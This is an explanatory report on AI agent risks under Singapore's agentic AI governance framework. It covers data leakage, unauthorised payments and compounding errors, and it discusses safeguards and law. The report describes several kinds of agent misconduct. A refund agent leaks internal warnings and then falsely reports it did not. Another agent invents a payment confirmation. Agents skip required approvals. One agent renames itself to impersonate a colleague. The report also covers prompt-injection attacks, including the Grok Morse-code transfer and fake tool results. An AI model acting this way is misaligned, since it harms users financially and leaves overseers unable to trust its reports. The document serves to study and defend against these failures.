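In the social assistance work, the testers examined whether the agent could distinguish the information an application needed from unnecessary personal details. IMDA reports in Version 1.5 that the agent included the unnecessary details in "a significant number of cases". According to its logged reasoning, it sometimes judged them relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to pass on everything it had received. An application for help with rent might therefore tell the agency about an illness that has no bearing on the claim. The agency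 is a legitimate recipient, but the applicant cannot take the data back.

IMDA gives no percentage for these failures. CSA's summary of the trial focuses on how the agent could guide applicants through a complex process and reduce the need for in-person help. Both accounts can be true, since an agent that fills in every box is helpful but also likely to overshare. The trial also found that the agent was vulnerable to attack. In some instances, a malicious chatbot persuaded it to open arbitrary web addresses.

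*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger exercise that covered both attacks and honest mistakes. AI safety institutes and other government bodies from Singapore, Japan, South Korea, the UK and elsewhere ran the tests jointly, with Singapore leading the strand on leakage of sensitive information and fraud. The testers gave two agents simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as retrieving another person's chat history. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a planted instruction. A third group had no attacker but contained a trap, such as a request to post a file of tweets, one of which included a password.

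The agent built on a larger, closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and the one built on a smaller, open model passed 23%. Leakage and fraud tasks had similar pass rates, about 35% overall. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, the best results reached about 99%.

The agents did not necessarily leak data in the other 65% of leakage tasks, because an agent also failed a harmless task if it refused outright, and it could fail a trap task because it could not operate the tools. Agents often failed to carry out harmless tasks, at a rate of around 30% in English. The testers ran each combination of model and language only once, and the AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. Seah and colleagues say that the main aim was to learn how to test agents. The results are better evidence that safe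 behaviour in conversation does not carry over to agents than they are of how often agents leak data.

### What agents get wrong about sensitive data

The joint exercise suggested that agents struggled with sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them, so the Singapore and Korean institutes tested this in a follow-up. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested three large models on 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees, processing a refund and writing public help articles. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times with each model, for 720 runs in total. Another model played the user.

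Only 15% to 58% of the runs were fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the environment. The agents met 80% to 100% of the individual safety criteria, but a single lapse, such as leaking someone's data, kept a run from counting as fully safe. An agent that met each of ten independent criteria 90% of the time would meet all ten in only about 35% of its runs (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

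The agents were good at protecting obviously secret data, such as passwords and the keys that give programs access to a service. They had more trouble when sensitivity depended on the recipient or on company policy. In one task, a pushy customer asked who was supplying a delayed laptop and at what price. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models did everything the task required but completed no run safely. The third never leaked protected information. In a Korean task, agents wrote help articles from support records and published customer details they should have anonymized.

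In one refund case, the customer's file contained internal warnings, including a "critical" risk level. The agent correctly reasoned that it must not share them and should refer the case to a supervisor. It then sent the customer a message listing them, and afterwards reported that it had not revealed them. The agent had recognised that the data was sensitive, but its message did not follow from its reasoning. This differs from the cause IMDA gives for leaks without an attacker, which is a failure to recognise data as sensitive.

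Other leaks began as errors. In several runs of an onboarding task, agents guessed a colleague's email address instead of looking it up, and sent the message to the wrong domain. If a stranger owns that domain, an agent can give personal data to an outsider even when it has correctly judged what the intended recipient may see.

The tests used invented companies and customers, and some agents in the flight-booking task remarked that they seemed to be in a demonstration. The two institutes' scores also differed even though they shared a test design. The percentages therefore would not apply to a real retailer, but the same kinds of mistake would probably occur there, since none depended on an unusual request.

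### When an agent alters data

Wrongly modified data, which IMDA added to this category in Version 1.5, may take longer to discover than a leak. Unlike a leaked record, an altered one misleads everyone who later relies on it, and it can also cause a leak. If a clinic's booking agent saves one patient's new phone number in the file of another patient with the same name, the next reminder will tell a stranger about a medical appointment.

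Baek and colleagues recorded an agent creating false data. Its task was to book flights and add them to the user's calendar. It clicked the payment button but did not check the page that followed. It then described a payment confirmation and a reservation page that its browser had never shown, and entered two flights in the calendar as confirmed. The user would have seen a complete itinerary and might have discovered the problem only at the airport.

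An agent can alter the data of someone other than its user. AsiaOne reported Ng's example of an agent that exploited a vulnerability in a gym's booking system to remove another person from a waitlist. In such a case, the organisation holding the data may not have deployed any agent, and it relies on its ordinary security to protect the data.

### What the law requires after a breach

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act 2012 defines a data breach to include unauthorised access, disclosure and modification, so an agent could cause one by overwriting a customer's record as well as by emailing it out. The Act makes no exception for breaches by software agents.

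An organisation with reason to believe that a breach has occurred must promptly assess whether it has to report it. PDPC's guidance allows up to 30 calendar days. The organisation must notify PDPC if the breach is likely to cause significant harm to the people affected or affects at least 500 people. It must do so as soon as practicable, and no later than three calendar days after concluding that the breach is notifiable. It must generally also tell the people affected if significant harm to them is likely, unless it has taken steps that make such harm unlikely or had already protected the data, for example through encryption.

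Suppose the refund agent sends Mr Lim's full name and credit card number to a stranger. Regulations under the Act treat that combination as likely to cause significant harm, so the retailer may have to report the breach even though it involves only one customer. If the agent sends out a list of 600 customers' orders, the number of customers affected is enough to make the breach notifiable. A breach that stays entirely within one organisation is not notifiable, though the organisation must still protect its data.

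The retailer keeps these duties even if it buys the agent from a vendor. A vendor that processes personal data for the retailer must report a suspected breach to it without undue delay, and the retailer then assesses the breach. An organisation that fails to make reasonable security arrangements can be fined up to S$1 million, or up to 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore if that turnover exceeds S$10 million.

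The Act does not bind individuals acting in a personal capacity, so a seller whose own assistant gives away an address has no duty to report it, though a marketplace company running the agent might. The Act also does not bind public agencies, which follow separate government rules, so it would not cover a social assistance agent operated by a ministry.

A company also has to notice the breach before it can assess it. The agent in the refund test reported that it had kept the warnings secret, and a hijacked agent may give its user a normal answer. A retailer that relies on its agent's summaries could miss the breach in either case, so it needs a separate record of what the agent read, what it sent and to whom.

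### Which defences help

The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 suggests that it is worth choosing a model with strong resistance to prompt injection. However, that resistance does not stop a malicious MCP server, and a model that ignores every planted instruction may still reveal too much to an honest but insistent customer.

Additional instructions are easy to add but unreliable. After the Google trial, IMDA suggested that the agent's logged reasoning could help developers write more specific instructions about which personal details to leave out. Elsewhere in Version 1.5, it advises organisations to prefer limits that software enforces, especially for riskier actions. A form that accepts only the required fields would be a stricter limit, but it cannot keep unnecessary personal details out of a box that asks applicants to describe their circumstances in their own words.

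The strongest protection is to keep data away from the agent. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, runs a payroll agent that never receives employees' salaries or bank details. Those stay inside a protected area of the hardware, and the agent handles only reference numbers. In its case study for Version 1.5, the company says this removes the risk of the agent leaking them. That is correct for salaries and bank details, because the agent never has them, but the approach works less well for an agent that must read and write about people's circumstances. The refund agent, for example, does not need card numbers, but it has to read Ms Tan's complaint to settle it.

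Some companies have employees vet outsiders' messages before an agent receives them. Stability Solutions, which builds data infrastructure, does this for its public-facing agent. This may be practical for a demonstration agent with few visitors, but a retailer receiving 200 complaints an hour would lose much of the savings it expected from using an agent.

Restricting where the agent can send data is often easier than teaching it what is sensitive. The retailer could build the email tool to send only to the address on file for the customer whose case is open. An attacker could then no longer have Mr Lim's records sent to an address he chose, and emails to a guessed address would also fail. The attacker could still try to have the records sent to his own registered address, so the retailer would also need to limit each query to the current customer's data. Even with both limits, the agent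 could tell Ms Tan that the retailer had marked her as a critical risk, because the file would be hers and the email would go to the right person.

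## How could an agent make a payment nobody authorised?

Even with limits on where it can send emails, the refund agent could still make a payment nobody authorised with the retailer's money. It could get the amount or payee wrong, skip a required approval, follow a third party's instructions, or use a permission broader than the retailer meant to give.

Only some of these payments are unauthorised in the framework's sense. In Version 1.5, IMDA defines unauthorised actions as those an agent takes "outside its permitted scope or authority", which includes skipping a required approval. If a payment is unwanted but within the permissions the deployer gave the agent, it is an erroneous action.

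| Route to a bad payment | Example with the refund agent | Category in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount or payee | It refunds S$400 for a S$40 kettle | Erroneous, and also unauthorised if the payment breaks a set limit |
| Skipped approval | It pays a large refund while a clerk is still considering the request | Unauthorised |
| Manipulation by a third party | Text in a complaint persuades it to pay a stranger | Unauthorised if its permissions exclude that payee or amount, otherwise erroneous |
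| Permission broader than meant | Told to "keep customers happy", it refunds a three-year-old kettle | Usually erroneous, because the retailer did give the permission |

IMDA does not sort payments by route, so the last column applies IMDA's general definitions. Manipulation is the hardest route to classify because IMDA treats prompt injection as a source of risk, not an outcome. If a fraudster gets an undeserved S$40 paid to the card he used for his purchase, the payment is erroneous. If he diverts Mr Lim's refund to his own card, and the retailer allows refunds only to the original card, the payment is unauthorised.

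### Wrong amounts and wrong payees

An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger cryptocurrency tokens worth about US$450,000, by its operator's estimate, after the stranger asked for about US$320. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists the incident as an error and reports that the agent transferred its entire holding of roughly 52 million tokens. The payment was about 1,400 times the sum requested, so even a generous cap on single payments would have stopped it.

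Smaller errors are harder to catch. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, for 1,600 attempts in all. In one task, the agent had to credit a customer for two returns and charge a processing fee for each. In 27 of 32 attempts, the agents subtracted the fees from the credits and then charged them again separately. Most of these attempts left the customer US$344.20 short. In another task, Claude Opus 5.5 had to pay two suppliers an instalment each, but in five of eight attempts it paid everything the client still owed them, which was US$21,320 too much. The double fee is an erroneous action. The overpayment is both erroneous and unauthorised, because the authorisation covered only the instalments.

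An agent can also pay out the correct total but divide it wrongly, and a check of the total alone would miss the error. In a task that required the agent to divide US$40,000 among three partners, 15 of 32 attempts paid out exactly US$40,000 but gave one partner US$165 too much.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested whether agents could buy data without wasting a client's money. Twelve models each attempted 80 tasks, paying simulated sellers in USDC, a cryptocurrency that tracks the US dollar. Of the 960 runs, 119 contained a payment or budget error. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent already had, the agent paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Agents also accepted prices above the listed one in 60 of 343 cases.

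The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it encountered, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine. Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra made no payment or budget errors and failed only one task each. These results come from one run per task with very small budgets, and the researchers' company operates the gateway the models ran through. But the gap between the best and worst models is too wide for those limits to explain.

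Checking spending against a budget would not have revealed the repeat charges. In one task with a budget of US$0.024, Sonnet 5.5 paid a seller twice for the same company filing and spent US$0.013 in total. Opus 5.5 refused the second charge, bought the document elsewhere at a higher price and spent US$0.022. Because Sonnet 5.5 spent less despite paying twice, the client would have had to compare receipts to notice the mistake.

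### Skipped approvals

Skipping an approval is the clearest case of an unauthorised action. Rupawalla measured how often agents did this on nine of the Bank-World tasks, where they had to submit certain payments to a queue and wait for a simulated manager to approve the specific action and amount. The agents made the payment in 255 attempts and broke the approval rule in 41 of them (16%). In 31 attempts they had no approval at all, in five they paid more than the manager had approved, and in five they paid US$20.47 too little.

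In one case, Gemini 4 Argon submitted a revised request, read that it was still pending, and transferred US$51,800 anyway, although it was authorised to transfer only US$43,650. In another attempt at the same task, it waited for approval before transferring the same amount. A deployer who tested the agent once might have seen only the attempt in which it waited. Grok 4.7 broke the rule in none of its 67 attempts, while Opus 5.5 broke it in 11 of 61, but Grok 4.7 fully completed fewer of the multi-turn tasks than Opus 5.5.

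The simulated bank carried out these transfers without approval. The approval rule was in the agent's instructions and in the queue, but the payment tool did not enforce it.

Agents may also skip checks that protect the buyer. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand marketplace in which agents traded for their users. Some agents confirmed deals before inspecting the item or before the scheduled delivery. On many real marketplaces, confirming receipt releases the money to the seller, so the buyer loses the best chance of a refund. All five models tested also tried to promise one item to several buyers, and they did so more often when the researchers added sales targets and deadlines. A user with one phone to sell could then owe it to two people without having agreed to either sale.

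### Payments that a third party brings about

In a real case, an attacker used the chatbot Grok to take cryptocurrency tokens worth about US$150,000. Grok could pass instructions to Bankrbot, a bot with direct access to a crypto wallet. The attacker first sent Grok's wallet a membership token that widened its permissions, then asked Grok to decode a message in Morse code. The message contained a transfer instruction, which Grok passed on, and Bankrbot sent the attacker three billion tokens.

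This case shows a weakness in a definition based on permissions. The attacker had expanded the agent's permissions beforehand, so the software may have treated the transfer as allowed even though the wallet's owner had never agreed to it. Deployers therefore have to control both what an agent is permitted to do and who can change those permissions.

Sellers can also manipulate an agent without changing its permissions. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents acting for customers searched, negotiated and paid in a simulated market of restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses filled their descriptions with invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors or prompt injections. The prompt injections often redirected every payment to the dishonest business when the agents ran on GPT-4o or two small open models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was practically immune.

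Sonnet 4.5 and every other model in the experiment had a different weakness. They favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. In some conditions Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. A seller with poor or expensive goods could therefore win business just by replying quickly, without any deception for a filter to detect.

Those models are now more than a year old, but newer ones still lose money to dishonest sellers. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran a simulated online business, and every one spent part of its purchasing budget on fraudulent suppliers, though the share varied too much between runs to rank the models reliably. Crude scams such as fake membership fees succeeded only three times in the whole evaluation. More than half of the money that reached fraudulent suppliers paid for defective batches from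 sellers whose prices looked normal. Human buyers also receive defective goods, and these agents had permission to choose suppliers, so most of these payments were bad purchases rather than unauthorised ones.

### Permissions broader than the user meant

People often want an agent to find a product but not to pay for it. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. A user who says "buy the best match" and connects a card has given the agent permission to pay, perhaps while thinking only of the search.

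Shimizu and colleagues tested how far agents go with such an instruction. Fifteen people read descriptions of a shopper, a product and the terms of sale, then decided as the shopper whether the agent should buy automatically, ask first or not buy. Sixteen models made the same kind of choice. The models went ahead in cases where the people would have stopped them, such as when the product suited the shopper poorly. Some bought even after reporting that essential product information was missing.

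The experiment did encourage the models to buy, by instructing them that the shopper did not want interruptions and that a recommendation alone would not complete the task. But real users give such instructions too, and an agent that follows them does not exceed any technical limit. The closest term in Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework is "semantic misalignment", which means that an agent misinterprets what the user wants. The purchase would be an erroneous action.

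The fifteen people disagreed about where to draw the line, so no general rule would suit everyone. Each person's earlier answers were a better guide. A simple program that learned from 30 to 40 of a person's decisions predicted their other decisions with a median score of 0.79, where 1 would be perfect. The program could not apply what it learned about clothes to hotels, so a user would have to teach it again for each kind of purchase.

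An agent can also overspend without transferring money to anyone, because every call to a language model or a paid service adds to a bill. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets. An agent that retries a failing step at a few cents per attempt can cost the deployer thousands of dollars before an operator notices. The cases show that a deployer can authorise each small charge without ever agreeing to the total, but they do not show how common overruns are, because Khan specifically looked for them.

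### Unauthorised acts that involve no payment

The same distinction applies to other actions. In October 2026, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, mentioned an experimental agent that had accessed non-public information in an Australian government system, AsiaOne reported. This is probably the intrusion that Tan Kiat How addressed in Parliament a week earlier. Ng also cited the agent that removed someone from a gym's waitlist.

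Both agents acted outside their authority, but for a different reason from the agents at the simulated banks. A user who wants a place in a gym class may be pleased to get one, and may never have told the agent to leave other people's bookings alone. But the user could not have authorised the agent to cancel another customer's booking, because only the gym or that customer had the right to do so. Spending limits and payment approvals would not have applied in either case, since no money moved.

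### How approval above a set amount works

The simplest payment safeguard is to require human approval above a certain amount. In Version 1.5, IMDA suggests that users could also set thresholds of their own. Suppose the retailer sets its threshold at S$100:

1. The refund agent writes a payment request with the amount, the card and the order number.
2. The payment software, not the language model, compares the amount with S$100.
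3. It pays a S$40 refund at once, but holds a S$400 refund and sends a clerk a short summary of the case.
4. The clerk approves or rejects that particular payment.
5. The software pays only if the amount and card still match what the clerk approved.

The last step would have blocked most of the violations at the simulated banks, where agents could pay without waiting for approval. IMDA also recommends in Version 1.5 that an action not go ahead if the approval system fails or nobody is available to approve it.

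The threshold cannot stop small payments from adding up. If the agent can make n payments of up to T each without approval, the retailer can lose up to n × T. At 200 refunds an hour, it could lose S$20,000 an hour without a clerk seeing any of the requests. A fraudster who knows the threshold can also split a large claim into several small ones. The retailer would also need to limit the total refunded per customer and per day.

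A threshold also doesn't stop a payment that the clerk approves by mistake. The clerk may be tired or trust the agent too much, or the agent's summary may leave out the detail that matters.

### Checking every payment against a fixed list

Software can also check who receives the money. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested such a check with 4,371 attacks from a public competition with US$6,500 in prizes. Participants tried to persuade an agent at a simulated bank to pay recipients that its policy didn't allow. Uchibeke replayed the attacks against 14 models, with and without a program that checked each transfer against the policy before it went through.

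At the three policy levels that allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 trials without the check and in none of 69,297 with it. Many attacks were variations by the same person, so the uncertainty is larger than these totals suggest. Uchibeke puts the upper limit at 0.38% of attackers' sessions.

Attackers obtained 112 of the 140 forbidden payments by writing a fake tool result into their own messages, which made it look as though the bank had already verified the recipient. This worked on seven of the models at least once. It could not affect the check, because the check compared the actual recipient with the list and did not use the conversation.

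Uchibeke's company develops the check, but the result does not depend on anyone's judgement of the transcripts, because a correctly written program always blocks payments to recipients who are not on its list. The test shows much less about whether the permitted payments were legitimate. With the check in place, 25,370 trials still ended in a payment, although every request came from an attack. The money went to approved recipients, but the program could not verify the stated reason for paying them. Likewise, if the retailer allows refunds only to the card used for a purchase, the check would accept a dishonest claim from that card's owner.

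### How signed mandates work

Shopping agents need a different safeguard, because their users cannot list every shop and product in advance. In Version 1.5, IMDA advises deployers to use standard commerce protocols, where applicable, when agents handle financial transactions. One such protocol is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). A Google Cloud director cited it at the launch of Version 1.0 as a foundation for secure agents, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world’s first governance framework for agentic AI*.

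AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. The original version of 2025 focused on users who stayed to approve the final purchase. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, analysed version 0.2, which came out in April 2026 and also lets an agent pay while its user is away. Suppose Ms Tan wants a new kettle for up to S$50 and leaves the purchase to her own shopping agent:

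1. The agent drafts two open mandates, one with limits on the purchase and one with limits on the payment.
2. A trusted screen shows her the limits, and she approves them. The signed mandates name the agent's digital key, so another agent cannot use them.
3. Ms Tan goes to work. The agent finds a kettle for S$45, and the shop signs a checkout that fixes the item and the price.
4. The agent creates two closed mandates for this checkout and signs them with its key. Both contain a hash, a short code that software computes from the checkout. Any change to the item or price would produce a different hash.
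5. The shop checks the purchase mandates, and the company that holds Ms Tan's payment details checks the payment mandates. Each verifies the signatures, the hash and her limits.
6. If everything matches, the company issues a payment credential for this purchase. The shop takes the payment, and receipts record what happened.

If Ms Tan stays, the agent fills the basket, then she approves the final item and price. This is safer, but she has to be available when the agent is ready to buy.

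The signatures make it very hard to change the price after the shop has signed, or to attach the payment to another basket, but they do not show that the agent chose well. A dishonest seller could describe a poor kettle as a good one, or hide a prompt injection in the product page, and the agent would then sign a valid mandate for the wrong product. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) pointed out this gap in the earlier version, where the cryptographic checks did not address errors or manipulation in the agent's reasoning before those checks.

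Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight high in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrated all eight on a system they built, because no complete public deployment was available. The attacks are therefore feasible, but nobody has measured how often they would succeed against real shoppers.

A mandate also protects Ms Tan only as far as it states her limits and the software enforces them. She may sign for "a kettle up to S$50" and forget to say that it must switch itself off. According to *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026), the specification for version 0.2 leaves limits on who may receive the money unenforced. A developer who follows it exactly could still build a system that accepts a payee the user had excluded.

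### A payroll agent with a ceiling

Terminal 3 applies a similar idea inside a company, using a payroll agent that never receives salary or bank details. In its case study for Version 1.5, the human resources director signs a digital credential before each monthly run. The credential states which employee records the agent can use, the compulsory contribution rates, the expense claim rules and the maximum combined bank transfer, which the director sets at total base salaries plus a margin.

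The protected hardware that holds the payroll data checks each of the agent's actions against the credential, blocks any the credential does not allow, and records the attempt in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Even if an attacker fully controlled the agent, the agent could not extend its own permissions.

The ceiling limits losses but cannot guarantee that each employee receives the right amount. If base salaries total S$500,000 and the director adds a margin of 5%, the agent could overpay by S$25,000 without exceeding the ceiling. It could also pay one employee too much and another too little, like the agents that divided US$40,000 wrongly, unless another rule caught the error. The hardware also cannot correct a mistake in the credential. If the director enters the wrong contribution rate, the system will enforce that rate for everyone.

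The arrangement suits payroll because a company knows in advance whom it will pay and roughly how much. A retailer does not know which customers will ask for refunds tomorrow. It could set a daily limit based on past refunds, but the limit would have to be high enough to cover a surge in refunds after a faulty batch of kettles, and on an ordinary day a fraudster could claim the unused amount.

### Who bears the loss

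CSA, GovTech and IMDA published a joint advisory on personal agents on 6 November 2026, after Meta launched its Muse agent in Singapore. According to Lee, the agencies told users that they remain responsible for what their agents do and may also be liable, depending on the circumstances and the law.

The agencies advised against giving agents access to bank accounts, card details or one-time passwords. Users should approve significant actions one at a time instead of choosing "always allow", and should set limits in the app's settings because an agent may not consistently follow instructions given in a chat. AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026) also reports the agencies' warning that scammers may hide instructions in websites and messages to make agents transfer money. After an incident, users should stop the agent, disconnect its accounts and look for payments they did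 not make. They should also save the activity records before deleting anything, because those records may be the only evidence of who caused the payment.

A user who followed all this advice would have an agent that could fill a basket but not pay for it. That would prevent most of the losses described in this section, but it would also rule out the autonomous purchases that companies are building payment protocols to support. The advisory is guidance and does not settle whether a bank, a shop or an agent provider must compensate the user.

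The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, uses "unauthorised" differently from IMDA. Under its E-Payments User Protection Guidelines, revised in December 2024, a payment is unauthorised if somebody initiates it without the account user's knowledge and consent, either of which can be implicit. The guidelines cover the accounts of individuals and sole proprietors. Customers are not liable if the bank's fraud or negligence caused the loss. If an independent third party caused it, customers who followed the security rules are not liable for losses of up to S$1,000. Customers whose own recklessness was the main cause must bear the loss.

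MAS developed these rules for payments by people, and it is unclear how they apply to agents. If Ms Tan connects her card and asks her agent to buy a kettle, she has probably consented to the purchase even if the agent picks a bad one. If a malicious website tricks the agent into paying a scammer, she has a better argument that she did not consent, because she neither knew of the payment nor wanted it. But the guidelines also tell customers not to share passwords and similar codes with third parties, and a bank could argue that she broke this rule by giving them to the agent.

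MAS deals separately with erroneous transactions, in which a customer's money goes to the wrong recipient. The bank should make reasonable efforts to recover the money, but the guidelines do not require it to replace what it cannot recover. The guidelines do not cover the retailer if it is a company, so whether it can recover its losses depends on general law and on its contracts with its bank and the agent's vendor. In Version 1.5, IMDA advises organisations to make each party's obligations clear in their contracts, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain.

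An agent can also commit its user to a deal before any money moves. The closest Singapore precedent is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which concerned two trading programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and in April 2017 a fault cut its trading program off from outside prices. B2C2, a trading firm, had written its program with a fallback price for when market data was missing, and the program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

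Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had traded at that price only by mistake. No human had chosen to make the trades when they happened, so the Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge mattered. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades. Quoine needed to show that the programmer had expected that only a mistaken buyer would accept the fallback price and had meant to exploit such a mistake. It could not, so the contracts stood, and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by reversing them.

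A retailer that lets an agent order stock may therefore be bound by a very bad price that no employee saw. But the court's reasoning relied on the programs being deterministic, which means that the same input always gave the same output and the programmer had determined what it would be. Nobody writes a fallback price into a language model, and the same request may produce a different offer the next day. A court would have to decide whether the relevant knowledge is that of the company that trained the model, the vendor that built the agent or the retailer that told it to order stock.

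## How do agents cause harm through mistakes, bias and disruption?

A clinic's booking agent that handles no money can still harm a patient by booking a scan for the wrong date. The other three outcomes on IMDA's list (erroneous actions, biased actions and disruption to connected systems) can all arise without an attacker, while an agent does routine work for its deployer.

### From a wrong date to a harmed patient

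IMDA's first example of an erroneous action in both versions of the framework is a wrong appointment. In version 1.0, IMDA also explains that an agent could take an erroneous action by making a wrong plan or calling a tool with the wrong input.

Suppose a doctor orders a scan to check a spot on Mdm Goh's lung. She needs a blood test first, because the scan requires a dye that can harm weak kidneys. The clinic has booked both for late December, when she will be abroad, so she asks the agent to move her appointments to 6 January.

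If the agent's plan is wrong, it might move the scan but leave out the blood test. Mdm Goh then arrives on 6 January without a result, and the clinic must postpone the scan or risk harming her kidneys. If the plan is right but the input is wrong, the agent might enter 06/01/2027 into a calendar that reads the month first. The calendar then saves the scan for 1 June, giving a possible cancer nearly five more months to grow.

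*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of why agents fail at long tasks, describes both kinds of fault. Agents omit steps that later steps depend on, and a faulty action "either fails outright or silently alters the environment". An appointment on 30 February would fail outright, and the agent would probably try again. If the agent booked 1 June by mistake, the calendar would report success because the date is valid.

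In Version 1.5, IMDA suggests using tools that require strict input formats and asking the agent to summarise its understanding before it proceeds. The summary might reveal that the agent had forgotten the blood test. It probably wouldn't reveal the wrong date, because the agent would correctly write "6 January" and the error would arise only when the calendar read the numbers. The clinic should therefore generate Mdm Goh's confirmation from the saved booking. It could also set the booking software to reject any slot after the doctor's deadline, which would work whatever the agent had misunderstood.

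### How errors build up

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all N steps succeed with probability pᴺ.

| Number of steps | All succeed at 99% per step | All succeed at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

If a clinic's agent made 100 bookings a day, with 20 steps each, and got each step right 99% of the time, the clinic could expect about 18 bookings a day to contain at least one error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that, at the same rate, the chance of completing a task without error falls below half at 69 steps. They treat this calculation only as a baseline, because real steps depend on one another and agents can recover from errors.

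One mistake often leads to others. If the agent opens the wrong patient's file at the third step, every later step will be wrong too. Models can also make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones in the text they are working from, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls "self-conditioning". Based on a manual review of failed runs, the paper estimates that something similar occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% in a simulated web shop and 48% in simulated household tasks. It notes that judging whether a single step was correct is subjective on such tasks.

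Failures also cluster on particular tasks. The research organisation METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A clinic's results could therefore be much better or worse than the average suggests, depending on how many of its bookings are unusual.

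### When agents correct themselves

An agent that notices a mistake can often repair it, which makes a large difference over a long task. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model and invented figures. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing beyond repair. If the agent never corrects itself, only about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without such a failure. If it has a 25% chance of correcting the error at each step, about 60% do.

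Agents are much more likely to correct a mistake when they receive an explicit sign that they are wrong. In *ASIWorld* (2026), agents had to survive, build and fight in a simulated world. Most eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after much trial and error. Every agent whose building site the software rejected eventually found a valid one. The agents did worse at preparing for later stages or remembering small details when no error message prompted them. Similarly, in a test that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. The booking agent would thus be more likely to notice a rejected date than a wrong date that the system accepted.

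Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The original mistake typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample excluded runs in which an agent caught the mistake in time, so the figures show how errors persist in runs that fail, but not how often agents make them. Another limitation is that an AI model, Claude, did the annotation.

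In another run the researchers describe, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. It used its administrator access to the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The chat system produced no errors because it permits administrators to rename accounts and doesn't treat waiting for a reply as a fault.

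### How reliable agents are now

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on GAIA and on simulated customer service. They ran each task five times to see whether agents that could complete it did so every time. For a task with success rate p, their consistency score is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the score measures consistency separately from ability.

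Consistency remained low for all the models. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on GAIA, even though the models became much more accurate. They generally coped well with technical faults such as tool timeouts, but many were sensitive to wording. At a clinic, for example, some models might respond differently to "move my scan" and "change my scan date", which should produce the same booking.

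The newest models broke the customer-service rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The customer-service test had only 26 tasks. The 15 models did not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, which both avoided payment errors in the data-buying test, so the results better reflect the agents companies were using in mid-2026 than the best agents now available.

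METR measures progress by the length of the tasks an agent can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR warned when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

A clinic, however, needs an agent that succeeds far more than 50% of the time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon but not a 99% one. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could heavily affect the result. An agent can therefore have a long time horizon without anyone knowing how long a task it can complete 99 times out of 100.

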